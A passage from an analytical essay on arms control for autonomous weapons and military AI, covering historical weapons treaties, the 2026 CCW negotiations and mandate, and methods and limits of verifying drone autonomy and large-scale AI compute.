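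The history of poison gas shows why a clear line matters. In 1899 the European powers promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poison gas. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which the promise did not cover, and both sides then used gas on a huge scale. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned all use of gas in war. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States held large stocks but hardly used gas on the battlefield against each other. Schelling thought the simplicity of "no gas" helped, because a rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much and where. Fear of retaliation probably helped more. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s and Japan gassed Chinese troops, neither of whom could retaliate with gas.

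The rule on submarines was also clear, but it failed as soon as war began. In 1936 the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking the ship. To do this the submarine had to surface, where a single gun could sink it, so a navy that obeyed would have lost most of the weapon's value. A German submarine torpedoed the liner Athenia without warning on the day Britain entered the war. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

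Lasers built to blind soldiers were much easier to give up, since armies have many other ways to disable an enemy. In 1995 the members of the CCW banned them before anyone had used them in war, but still allowed range-finders and other military lasers. The ban had 111 members by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Its members include the United States, Russia and China.

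The military value of a weapon can also change after a treaty is signed. Members of the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, have destroyed more than 50 million of them, although the United States, Russia, China and India did not join. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw, because they wanted mines to slow a possible Russian invasion.

Missile treaties show that states will sometimes limit even their most valuable weapons. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each already had more than enough weapons to destroy the other, satellites could count silos, and only two governments had to agree. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The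 treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, although President Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year. No treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals.

An agreement with more members is more likely to be broken, because each member might cheat. If every member had an independent 2% chance of breaking an agreement in a given year, the chance of a year without a breach would be 96% for two members, 83% for the nine nuclear-armed states, and only 8% for the CCW's 128 members. Most breaches would not end an agreement, though, and a breach by a country with no rivals would hardly affect the risk of war.

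### Do treaties change what states do?

Every member of a treaty can comply with it even if the treaty has not changed any state's behavior. Suppose 90 of 100 states have no interest in a weapon and sign a ban on it, while the other ten want the weapon, stay out and build it. Only non-members build the weapon, but the same ten states would have built it without the ban.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), a statistical study of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They used each government's record on other agreements to estimate how inclined it was to join treaties in general. They then compared members with non-members that had a similar inclination and were alike in other ways that might affect a state's interest in the bomb. Members were still significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

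This is better evidence than a simple count of members and non-members, but it does not remove the problem. Ideally, the comparison would be between governments with the same private intentions, and a government that likes treaties in general may or may not want a bomb. Sweden gave up its research on a nuclear weapon at about the time it signed, and it is hard to tell whether it did so because of the treaty or had already decided to. Iraq and Libya joined and then pursued nuclear weapons in secret.

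The result also transfers poorly to AI weapons. A nuclear programme takes years and needs rare materials and large plants, and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections. But a state could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous with new software. Still, the finding suggests that some arms treaties do more than record what states wanted anyway, which sceptics deny.

### Which limits would make war less likely?

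Most proposals on autonomous weapons grew out of international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight and protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded once an armed conflict exists. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) also applies only to armed conflicts, so a CCW rule on how to attack would not cover an armed drone that follows a rival's ship in peacetime. Rules on design and testing could still help, since states have to follow them before a war.

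The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, meaning those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that such weapons would struggle to recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, and that police forces and armed groups might acquire them too. These are strong reasons for a ban, but they have little to do with how wars start.

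Rival forces in the South China Sea or the Black Sea meet in ships and aircraft. A drone programmed to attack patrol boats would remain legal under this ban, even though a strike on one boat could kill ten sailors. Lin-Greenberg's wargame suggests that deaths like these are the most likely to raise q, the chance that an incident turns into fighting. The ban could lower q on land borders where soldiers stand close together, such as the one between the two Koreas. It could also reduce c, the harm per war, by sparing some soldiers and civilians. The ban draws a fairly clear line, but Ukraine and Russia both use drones heavily against infantry, and neither would readily promise to keep those drones dependent on a radio link that the enemy can jam.

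**A ban on unpredictable systems.** This ban would lower p, the chance that an encounter becomes an incident, by keeping some unreliable machines out of service. States could accept it more easily than most limits, since commanders don't want weapons that behave erratically. A treaty could help even if armies would usually avoid such weapons anyway, because a government that fears falling behind may cut its testing short, and it has less reason to do so if its rival has promised not to.

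The wording under discussion in Geneva would weaken the effect. It treats a system as unpredictable if its user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires, which mostly means its effects on civilians. A drone boat in open sea could count as predictable and still provoke a rival's warship. Each state would also judge its own systems, without knowing how they would react to a rival's secret ones.

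**Limits on where and how long a weapon can operate** attract less attention than bans, but they may do more to reduce the risk of war. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS wanted states to keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter, limit how long their missions last and make sure that they could be switched off in time. A drone boat that cannot leave an area well inside its own country's waters will meet fewer foreign ships, which lowers n. One that shuts down after six hours cannot fight on for days after a ceasefire, which lowers c. But navies want autonomous craft partly for long patrols far from home, so they are likely to interpret such limits loosely.

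**A cap on swarms.** A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate. If a naval base can shoot down 200 drones in one attack, a rival with 150 long-range attack drones would gain nothing from a surprise swarm, but a rival with 600 could get 400 through. A cap below the number that overwhelms defences could lower d, the number of deliberate attacks, and reduce the temptation to strike first in a crisis.

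A limit on massed drones is difficult because drones are hard to count. In 1922 the leading naval powers capped their battleships, each of which took years to build in an open dockyard, and the caps lasted until Japan left the system in 1936. By contrast, Ukraine alone made about two million drones in 2024. Four groups of 150 drones can also attack together without formally counting as one swarm, and many of the drones in an army's stores could be used for either reconnaissance or attack. Because massed drones are also becoming central to how armies fight, a limit on them fails nearly all of Scharre and Lamberth's conditions.

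**Keeping autonomous systems away from nuclear forces.** Two rivals could agree not to send autonomous craft into areas where each other's missile submarines patrol, or not to use drones to follow missile trucks. Even partial success could matter a lot. In the earlier example of 20 mobile launchers, if the rival's chance of destroying each one falls from 95% to 90%, its chance of destroying them all falls from 36% to 12%. The owner would then have less reason to plan to launch at the first warning, so q for nuclear war would fall.

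Scholars proposed similar zones for submarines in the Cold War, but the superpowers never agreed on any. Describing a zone reveals roughly where a navy's submarines hide. The United States is now better at hunting submarines, so it would give up more than China and would probably want something in return, such as Chinese limits on missiles or drones near Taiwan. Satellites would still search for missile trucks under any agreement about drones.

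**A ban on attacking nuclear command networks.** A leader who loses contact with the missile force may assume that a nuclear strike is coming. A ban on attacks on these networks, by people or AI, would lower q in a crisis. It would also lower c, because leaders need working communications to end a war. Only a few governments would have to agree.

The United States and the Soviet Union set an encouraging precedent in their 1972 missile treaties, when they promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to monitor the other. Later treaties, including New START, repeated the promise. But James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) points out that some warning and communication systems now serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A state planning a conventional war would want to disable those systems, so it would give up a useful option by agreeing not to interfere with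 them. Spying on a network also leaves much the same traces as preparing to shut it down.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The Geneva talks cover none of the limits on swarms, nuclear forces or command networks. The Group of Governmental Experts there has followed a two-tier approach, which France and other European states proposed in 2022. It bans autonomous weapons that soldiers could not use in line with humanitarian law and regulates all others, for example by requiring human control and testing. The approach appeals to military powers because it doesn't condemn autonomy as such. But the ban may add nothing, since a weapon that cannot be used lawfully is already illegal.

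The group held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The next week, its chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed elements "a monumental result" at a preparatory meeting, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. These are elements of a possible agreement and are not binding on any state.

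After more than a decade of talks, the group's main achievement was a definition that covers systems able to identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The chairman explained on the group's last day, according to a United Nations transcript, that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose both its timing and the specific target or group of targets. An enemy formation that officers have identified counts as a specific group, but a whole class of targets does not.

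This is close to the Pentagon directive's line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The American delegation called the definition one of the group's two most important advances. The United States could probably accept it so easily because most of its current weapons would remain permitted.

Under the elements, states should also operate these weapons within a responsible human chain of command and limit the target types, duration and area of each operation. They should be able to switch the weapons off where feasible, and they should guard against automation bias.

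The group dropped some stricter rules before it finished the document. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. The ICRC later noted that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but did not get into the final document. The document also omitted both the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people and a rule that would have allowed attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. France listed four further omissions: the technical details of testing, how accountability would work in practice, legal reviews of modified systems, and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission.

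That last omission matters for interstate risk. If a drone can widen its own search area when it finds nothing, its owner cannot say in advance whether it will cross a border. The December 2025 draft would have required states to prevent weapons from making significant changes of this kind without human intervention.

Some governments also interpreted the remaining text as narrowly as they could. Turkey joined the consensus but stated for the record that "must" only repeats each state's existing obligations. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding agreement.

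### Who wants a binding treaty?

Many states are willing to negotiate limits on AI weapons. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an alliance of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text from the CCW's expert group. The core of these states had made the same offer a year earlier, in a joint paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted on behalf of a wider set of countries. At the November conference, the alliance counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement, according to the legal news service Jurist.

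On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to move on to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The General Assembly decides by majority, so no state could block the resolution, but it does not oblige anyone to negotiate.

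The United States argued in a paper of 4 November that a non-binding document would be best, because governments could update it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about updating has some force, because armed forces change their software every few weeks and treaties last for decades. But a treaty could set general duties, such as testing after every major change, and leave the technical details to an annex that is easier to amend.

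Russia went further, telling the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. It considers the CCW the best place to discuss the subject, and it can block any decision there.

China's position is less clear. In September its delegation said only that it supported the development of rules and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. In a 2022 working paper, China had proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it described these as lethal systems that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately and that can learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so if China still holds this view, it could sign such a ban without giving up anything it plans to build.

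European governments agree on the aim more than on the method. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and warned that more discussion would settle nothing. Switzerland also wants a binding agreement, but would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. France said it could support negotiations and would also work on any mandate everyone could accept. Britain asked for a way forward with broad support and did not call for a treaty. India opposes anything that would stigmatise the technology. In Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Lex International, a group that funds work on a treaty, names India, Israel, the United States and Russia as key opponents of negotiations.

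The pattern fits Scharre and Lamberth's account. Most states that want a treaty have few autonomous weapons to give up, while the main opponents make them or expect to need them. The vote of 163 to 5 therefore makes an agreement between rivals look closer than it is.

### The November mandate

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November to decide what the expert group should do next. The main proposals differed on the kind of text, the deadline and the number of meetings.

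| Proposal | Kind of text | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol to the CCW | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference's own papers | New protocol to the CCW | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
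| Adopted decision | Text whose legal status is left open | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

The decision requires the group to draft a text on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should carry it out, but does not use the word "negotiate". The group must also consider whether the law needs further development and recommend in its report whether members should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The members endorsed the September elements as the starting point for this work.

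In 2027 the group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and its chair will report on progress to the annual meeting of 10 to 12 November. Its final report is due at the annual meeting in 2028. The next full review conference is in 2031, the year the American plan would have ended.

The new mandate goes further than the old one, which only allowed the group to formulate elements. The Swiss foreign ministry called the decision "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Campaigners were less pleased, and Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

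Fihn's description seems closer to the truth, because the group works by consensus and any of the 128 members can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028. The conference's members could not even agree on an agenda or rules of procedure, and Jurist reports that Russia raised procedural objections. Unless American or Russian policy changes, the most likely result is a non-binding text or another extension.

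Even so, the talks may have some value for relations between rivals. Russia, China, India and the United States all take part, and the American delegation suggested that states build confidence by exchanging information about how they test and control autonomous weapons. Ten days of meetings cost about $350,000, less than a tenth of the price of a single modern Patriot missile. A bigger concern than the expense is that governments could use two more years of talks as an excuse not to pursue narrower agreements with their rivals.

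### A treaty without the military powers

Supporters of a treaty do not need consensus to start negotiating. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of its members can call a conference, open to all states, to negotiate a new protocol. That takes 65 of the 128 members, and 66 had already said they were ready to negotiate. Panama suggested in September that states explore this route. However, some of the 66 may not be willing to override the United States and Russia. The article also provides for new protocols to be adopted in the same way as the CCW itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could attend the conference and demand a veto.

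States could also negotiate outside the CCW, either in a separate process, as they did for mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, or under the General Assembly, as they did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. Some supporters of binding rules dislike these routes. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the subject to another forum, and South Korea argued that any process needs to include all the major military states.

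The best argument for going ahead is that a treaty can affect countries that never sign it. The United States stayed out of the Ottawa Convention but used hardly any anti-personnel mines in the treaty's first 25 years. Public disapproval of mines may have contributed, though American forces also fought few wars in which they needed them. A treaty could also restrict arms companies, since firms in member states would have to stop making banned weapons for any buyer. Because the treaty wouldn't need consensus, its members could include the ban on targeting people that the expert group left out.

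The argument for a ban treaty is much weaker when the goal is to reduce interstate risk. A limit reduces the danger between two rivals mainly if both accept it, and the most dangerous pairs would not. The United States, Russia and China would probably all stay outside the treaty. Pakistan has called for a ban since 2013, but India opposes one, so the treaty would bind either neither country or only Pakistan. Even decades of full compliance by countries such as Brazil and Ireland would not make war between major powers less likely.

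A treaty that only one side joined could even raise the risk. If Finland gave up autonomous weapons that Russia kept, Russia might expect an easier victory, and d would rise. Finland's withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention suggests that its government takes this danger seriously. Other states with hostile neighbours would probably stay out of such a treaty, or leave it when they felt threatened, as the Baltic states left the Ottawa Convention.

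Negotiators could reduce this problem by making the duties reciprocal. Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted the 1925 ban on gas only towards states that had also joined, and only as long as their enemies kept it. Finland could join an autonomous weapons treaty on the same terms without giving up weapons that Russia kept, and the treaty would begin to limit both countries if Russia ever joined. Delaying the whole treaty until every major power had joined would be safer still for Finland, but could keep it from taking effect for decades. The 1996 ban on nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and thirty years later some still have not.

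## Can compliance with limits on military AI be verified?

States can verify some limits on military AI, mainly those on things they can see from outside, such as how many large drones a rival owns or where it runs its biggest data centres. They cannot yet verify in advance that a drone will attack only when a person orders it to, because that depends on software, which the owner can hide from inspectors and replace after they leave. Better tools would help, but a government must also be willing to let its rival inspect its forces with them, and it often has good reason to refuse.

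### Why states refuse inspectors

Arms races are expensive for both sides, so a deal to stop one should usually benefit both. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating, the common explanation, only partly explains why such deals are rare, because a state can prove it is complying by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. A deal therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the other side would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal. For some weapons, no level of openness meets both conditions.

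The openness a deal needs depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In a simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, a state keeps its promise if:

**(s + t × (1 − s)) × R ≥ s × G − k**

Here s is the chance that a year of secret work produces the banned weapon, and t is the chance that the rival notices the work if it has not yet succeeded. R is the value of the deal's rewards, which the cheater loses once the rival finds out. G is what the cheater gains by having the weapon, and k is the cost of the secret work. With the invented values R = 5, G = 40, k = 1 and s = 0.1, the rival must have at least a 56% chance of noticing. If s rises to just 0.12, the required chance rises to 73%. A weapon that a state can acquire quickly therefore needs much closer watching, which makes limits on software especially hard.

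Iraq had suspended its work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. Inspectors needed access to the office because it was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes. But the office also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think that full inspections would have prevented the war. This is hard to prove, because some American officials wanted to remove Saddam anyway, but the case shows that a state may obstruct inspectors even after it has stopped its weapons work.

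The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s didn't need inspectors because spies and newspapers could follow the building of battleships. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 weapon technologies to explain why the conflict between openness and security is worse for some than for others. If the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also used throughout the armed forces and the economy, a close look reveals many other secrets. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but nuclear plants are few and separate from other industries, so many states accept inspectors there. Warships are widespread but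 easy to recognise. Drones and cyber weapons are both widespread and hard to tell from civilian products. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", and the only agreement they found for any technology in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

Both theories apply to AI, though not equally to all of it.

| What inspectors would check | Can they tell military from civilian use? | What else might they learn? |
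|---|---|---|
| A nuclear warhead | Yes, it has no civilian use | Its design, but little about other forces |
| A large data centre | They can see the building but not what it computes | Company secrets, customers' data and the parameters of AI models |
| Drone software | Hardly, since similar code can follow a tractor or a tank | How the drone finds targets, and so how to evade it |

Vaynman and Volpe expect these problems to doom treaties on military AI in general. Their forecast is more convincing for drones than for data centres, where it seems too sweeping. The largest data centres, like nuclear plants, are expensive, conspicuous and few in number, and engineers may be able to check what these centres compute without exposing the contents.

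### A detector that revealed only one fact

American and Soviet negotiators found a way to check a weapon without exposing its secrets. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which had three warheads, but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which had one. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister on a truck, and the Americans worried that some canisters might contain an SS-20. Opening them all would have shown the Americans a modern missile that the treaty did not cover.

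The solution was to count warheads from outside the canister, as FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes. Warheads give off neutrons, and three produce a different pattern from one. In the summer of 1989, American inspectors measured missiles of both types at two Soviet bases to set a benchmark. On later visits they held their detectors against the canisters while Soviet escorts watched, and both sides kept the data. If a missile's reading was not within 50% of the benchmark, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, regardless of the readings.

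Random opening alone is a weak check. If one of nine canisters at a base held a banned missile, a visit in which inspectors opened one canister would find it one time in nine, and three such visits would find it 30% of the time. Random opening and the neutron readings together made cheating very risky.

Coe and Vaynman credit another sensor with helping to make the treaty possible. The first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, failed after the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, which American officials later realised they could not accept at their own factories. In the second round, the Americans proposed monitoring a single Soviet missile plant with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of permitted ones. It also helped that the Soviet leadership had decided its generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste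 and incompetence.

The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned, and without inspectors on site even a good detector could not help verify compliance. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019.

No existing detector can distinguish an autonomous drone from one that needs a person's order to attack, because the two weigh the same, look the same and give off the same heat. A technician can also change a drone's software in minutes, whereas a missile crew needs time and equipment to swap one missile for another.

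### Checking drones and their operators

Inspectors can count large weapons. Gubrud and Altmann point out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to check, because most of them have no room for a person. Altmann adds in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and underwing missile mounts. But about 40 countries already own armed drones, and Altmann accepts that they will not give them up soon.

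A count could support a cap on large drones or crewless warships, which need runways or ports that satellites can watch. It would not work for small drones, because a soldier can attach a grenade to one bought in a shop. A count also would not show whether any of the drones choose their own targets.

**Visits to command posts** could provide indirect evidence. If inspectors found ten control consoles at a base with 400 attack drones, they could reasonably doubt that a person would choose each target in a mass attack. Altmann suggests watching for similar signs in combat, such as reactions too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could direct. These signs would justify suspicion but would not be proof. Armies are also especially reluctant to let foreigners see command posts, for much the same reason that Iraq kept them out of the Special Security Office.

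**Sealed logs.** Gubrud and Altmann proposed to check after each attack whether a person had ordered it, instead of trying to prove beforehand that a drone could not attack alone. Their scheme works as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, the identities of the operator and commander, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
2. A program turns this record into a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes a single bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
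3. A "glass box", a tamper-proof device whose design is public, stores the hash with the time of the order.
4. Just after the attack, the station sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which has recorded when the weapon fired. The order must have come before the shot.
5. Inspectors from an international organisation collect the codes from time to time. The army keeps the records.
6. Months later, when the records no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation asks for some of them, computes their hashes again and compares the codes.

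A drone that destroys itself in the attack would send its data to the control station beforehand. The organisation would only need to check a random sample of the attack records. If 1% of an army's logged attacks lacked a human order, a sample of 300 records would have a 95% chance of including at least one such attack.

Altmann expects the extra equipment to cost almost nothing compared with the weapons, since armies already routinely record remote-controlled attacks. The glass boxes still have to be developed and tested, first in simulations and then on real weapons. Nobody has yet systematically studied how a state might cheat.

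Some ways of cheating are easy to foresee. The hash shows that nobody altered the record after sealing it, but not that the record was accurate when sealed. An army could have an operator press a button at every software prompt. Even without intending to cheat, an operator who accepted every suggestion within two seconds would produce a perfect log. An unregistered drone would leave no log.

The logs would also be of limited use in a crisis. If a drone boat sinks a patrol boat and its log contains a human order, the log shows that the owner kept the treaty, but also that the attack was deliberate. A log with no order would fit the owner's claim of an accident, but a government that wanted to deny an attack could have programmed the boat to fire without one. The scheme would probably do more to make armies keep people involved in routine operations than to calm a rival after an incident. Altmann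 suggests that states could use it as a confidence-building measure before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes.

**Software attestation.** Inspectors could instead examine a drone's program directly, but Altmann thinks armies would find this far too intrusive. It would also prove little, because the army could load different software after the inspection. Attestation tries to solve the second problem. A secure chip in the drone computes a hash of the program as it loads, signs it with a secret key and sends it to the inspectors, who compare it with the hash of an approved version. If the army loads different software, the hashes won't match.

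Many commercial computers already have some version of this protection, but a weapon's owner has far more opportunity to defeat it. An engineer who extracts the key can sign any code, and a technician can add a second small computer that the secure chip does not check. The hash also identifies a program but does not show what it does. Inspectors would still have to search the approved version for a hidden autonomous mode, which would require the access that armies are least willing to give.

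A state can use **satellites and intelligence** to monitor a rival without its permission. Gubrud and Altmann expected that a state would struggle to hide the large-scale tests that a powerful autonomous weapon requires. This is less reassuring now, because engineers can do much of the testing in simulation and the rest with drones that look remotely piloted. Spies and defectors can reveal what satellites cannot detect, but no government can count on them. The outside world learned of much of Iraq's hidden biological weapons programme only because Saddam's son-in-law fled after a family quarrel. An army can also take apart drones it captures in war, as Ukraine has done, but that evidence comes too late to prevent the war.

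### Checking large-scale AI

The biggest AI projects are easier to check than drones because they need thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a large staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules on work that takes thousands of AI chips several months. Inspectors would have to check that a country describes its declared work accurately and that it does no undeclared work, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The paper proposes six layers of checks, each of which could eventually be enough to verify compliance if the others failed.

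| Layer | How it works | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of the programs they run | Partly, but a state could probably defeat today's versions |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | No |
| Sensors | Meters show how hard the chips worked, and secure computers repeat samples of the declared work | No |
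| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Nearly |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Nearly |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information by their usual means | Yes |

The methods that rely on people could start soonest, but it is unclear how well they would work. If each person who knew about a violation had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a secret project with 500 staff would almost certainly be reported within the year, while one with 20 staff would have an 82% chance of staying secret. In reality, these chances are not independent, because a government that punishes one informer frightens the others.

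*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how inspectors could locate chips, rule out large training runs, and confirm that the model they test is the one in use. Inspectors can locate declared chips without new technology by visiting a data centre, counting the chips, and installing cameras to check that none leave.

Inspectors could rule out a large training run by restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a chatbot's short text answers, but not the huge volume of corrections that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment. They also describe secure processors that would sit beside AI chips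 and compare the chips' memory with the declared work. They estimate that one version would take less than two years to design and test.

Testing a rival's model raises the problem of secrecy again, because the owner does not want to hand over the parameters and the inspectors may not want to reveal their tests. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip, could run the test using only code approved by both sides, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. But today's chips may not be secure enough to withstand an attack by a determined state. The tests are also immature, so inspectors might confirm that they had the right model and still not know how it would behave in a war.

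Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of these methods needed years of research. Physical inspection is still the main exception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

Some newer proposals are cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that an auditor on a video call could direct data centre staff to show particular chips. An exporter could also require a buyer to return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, which the buyer could not do if it had secretly resold them. These methods are meant for enforcing export controls, but they would give governments practice in verification before a later treaty.

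*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a more ambitious design, a device that computes a hash of all the data entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors keep the hashes and can later ask for the data behind some of them. If an operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing this.

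The hardest part is building a device that neither side can rig, because no single technique can guarantee that a chip has no hidden flaws. Cankaya and colleagues address this with passive splitters that divide the light in an optical fibre, so that each side can check the other's processors with its own equipment. They estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would stop the results of secret work from being transmitted out of the data centre, but it would not stop the work itself. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the results out on a disk.

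Hidden data centres are probably the weakest point in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that satellites can reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to locate data centres with only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but could attribute the other 4.5 million only to China as a whole or to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners.

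Intelligence agencies know more than this, and Scher and colleagues expect them to have already found most large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could also track new chips from the factory, because so few companies make them. Chips already in use are harder to find, and the difficulty grows as the amount of computing power that matters gets smaller.

### Why compute monitoring misses small targeting models

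The amount that matters for most AI weapons is very small. Engineers estimate the arithmetic needed to train many modern models with a simple rule:

**Operations = 6 × parameters × units of data**

For each unit of data, such as a fragment of a word or a small patch of an image, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about four more per parameter to calculate how to correct it.

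Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion units of data takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. One modern accelerator doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days. Software that recognises ships or tanks can need much less computation, since some free models that do this have only a few million parameters.

California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, about 830,000 times what this model needs for training. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require approval at 10²² operations, which is still 83 times what the model needs. It would also leave 16 H100 chips unmonitored, enough to train the model in just over five hours.

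Adapting an existing model takes even less computation. The Chinese military chatbot ChatBIT was made by training a 13-billion-parameter model further on 100,000 records. If the records averaged 500 tokens each and the model went through them once, this training took about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one accelerator could do in less than three hours.

Lowering the threshold enough to catch the targeting model would require inspectors to account for every accelerator in the world, because each one could train about a hundred such models a year. Inspectors would also have to check gaming computers, since a graphics card a tenth as fast could train one in five weeks. Compute monitoring could therefore help verify a halt in training very large models, but not a ban on drones that choose their own targets.

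### Who should build the missing tools?

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control. Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements that any trained expert could repeat, such as neutron readings, but AI has no equivalent. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet determine whether a model will do something dangerous in a way that other experts would accept. Two governments might sign an agreement in good faith and still be unable to show that their own systems would comply with it. Diplomats cannot solve this problem, so Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to define which abilities a treaty should cover and how to measure them.

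They also want states to agree on which parts of a military system inspectors may see, such as its code, parameters, training data or logs. They propose monitoring computing power only in military AI, which would spare civilian companies. This assumes that computing power predicts danger better in military systems than in civilian ones, a hypothesis they say researchers should test. It is plausible for large planning systems but looks doubtful for drones, because a dangerous drone model can take only a few days to train on one chip.

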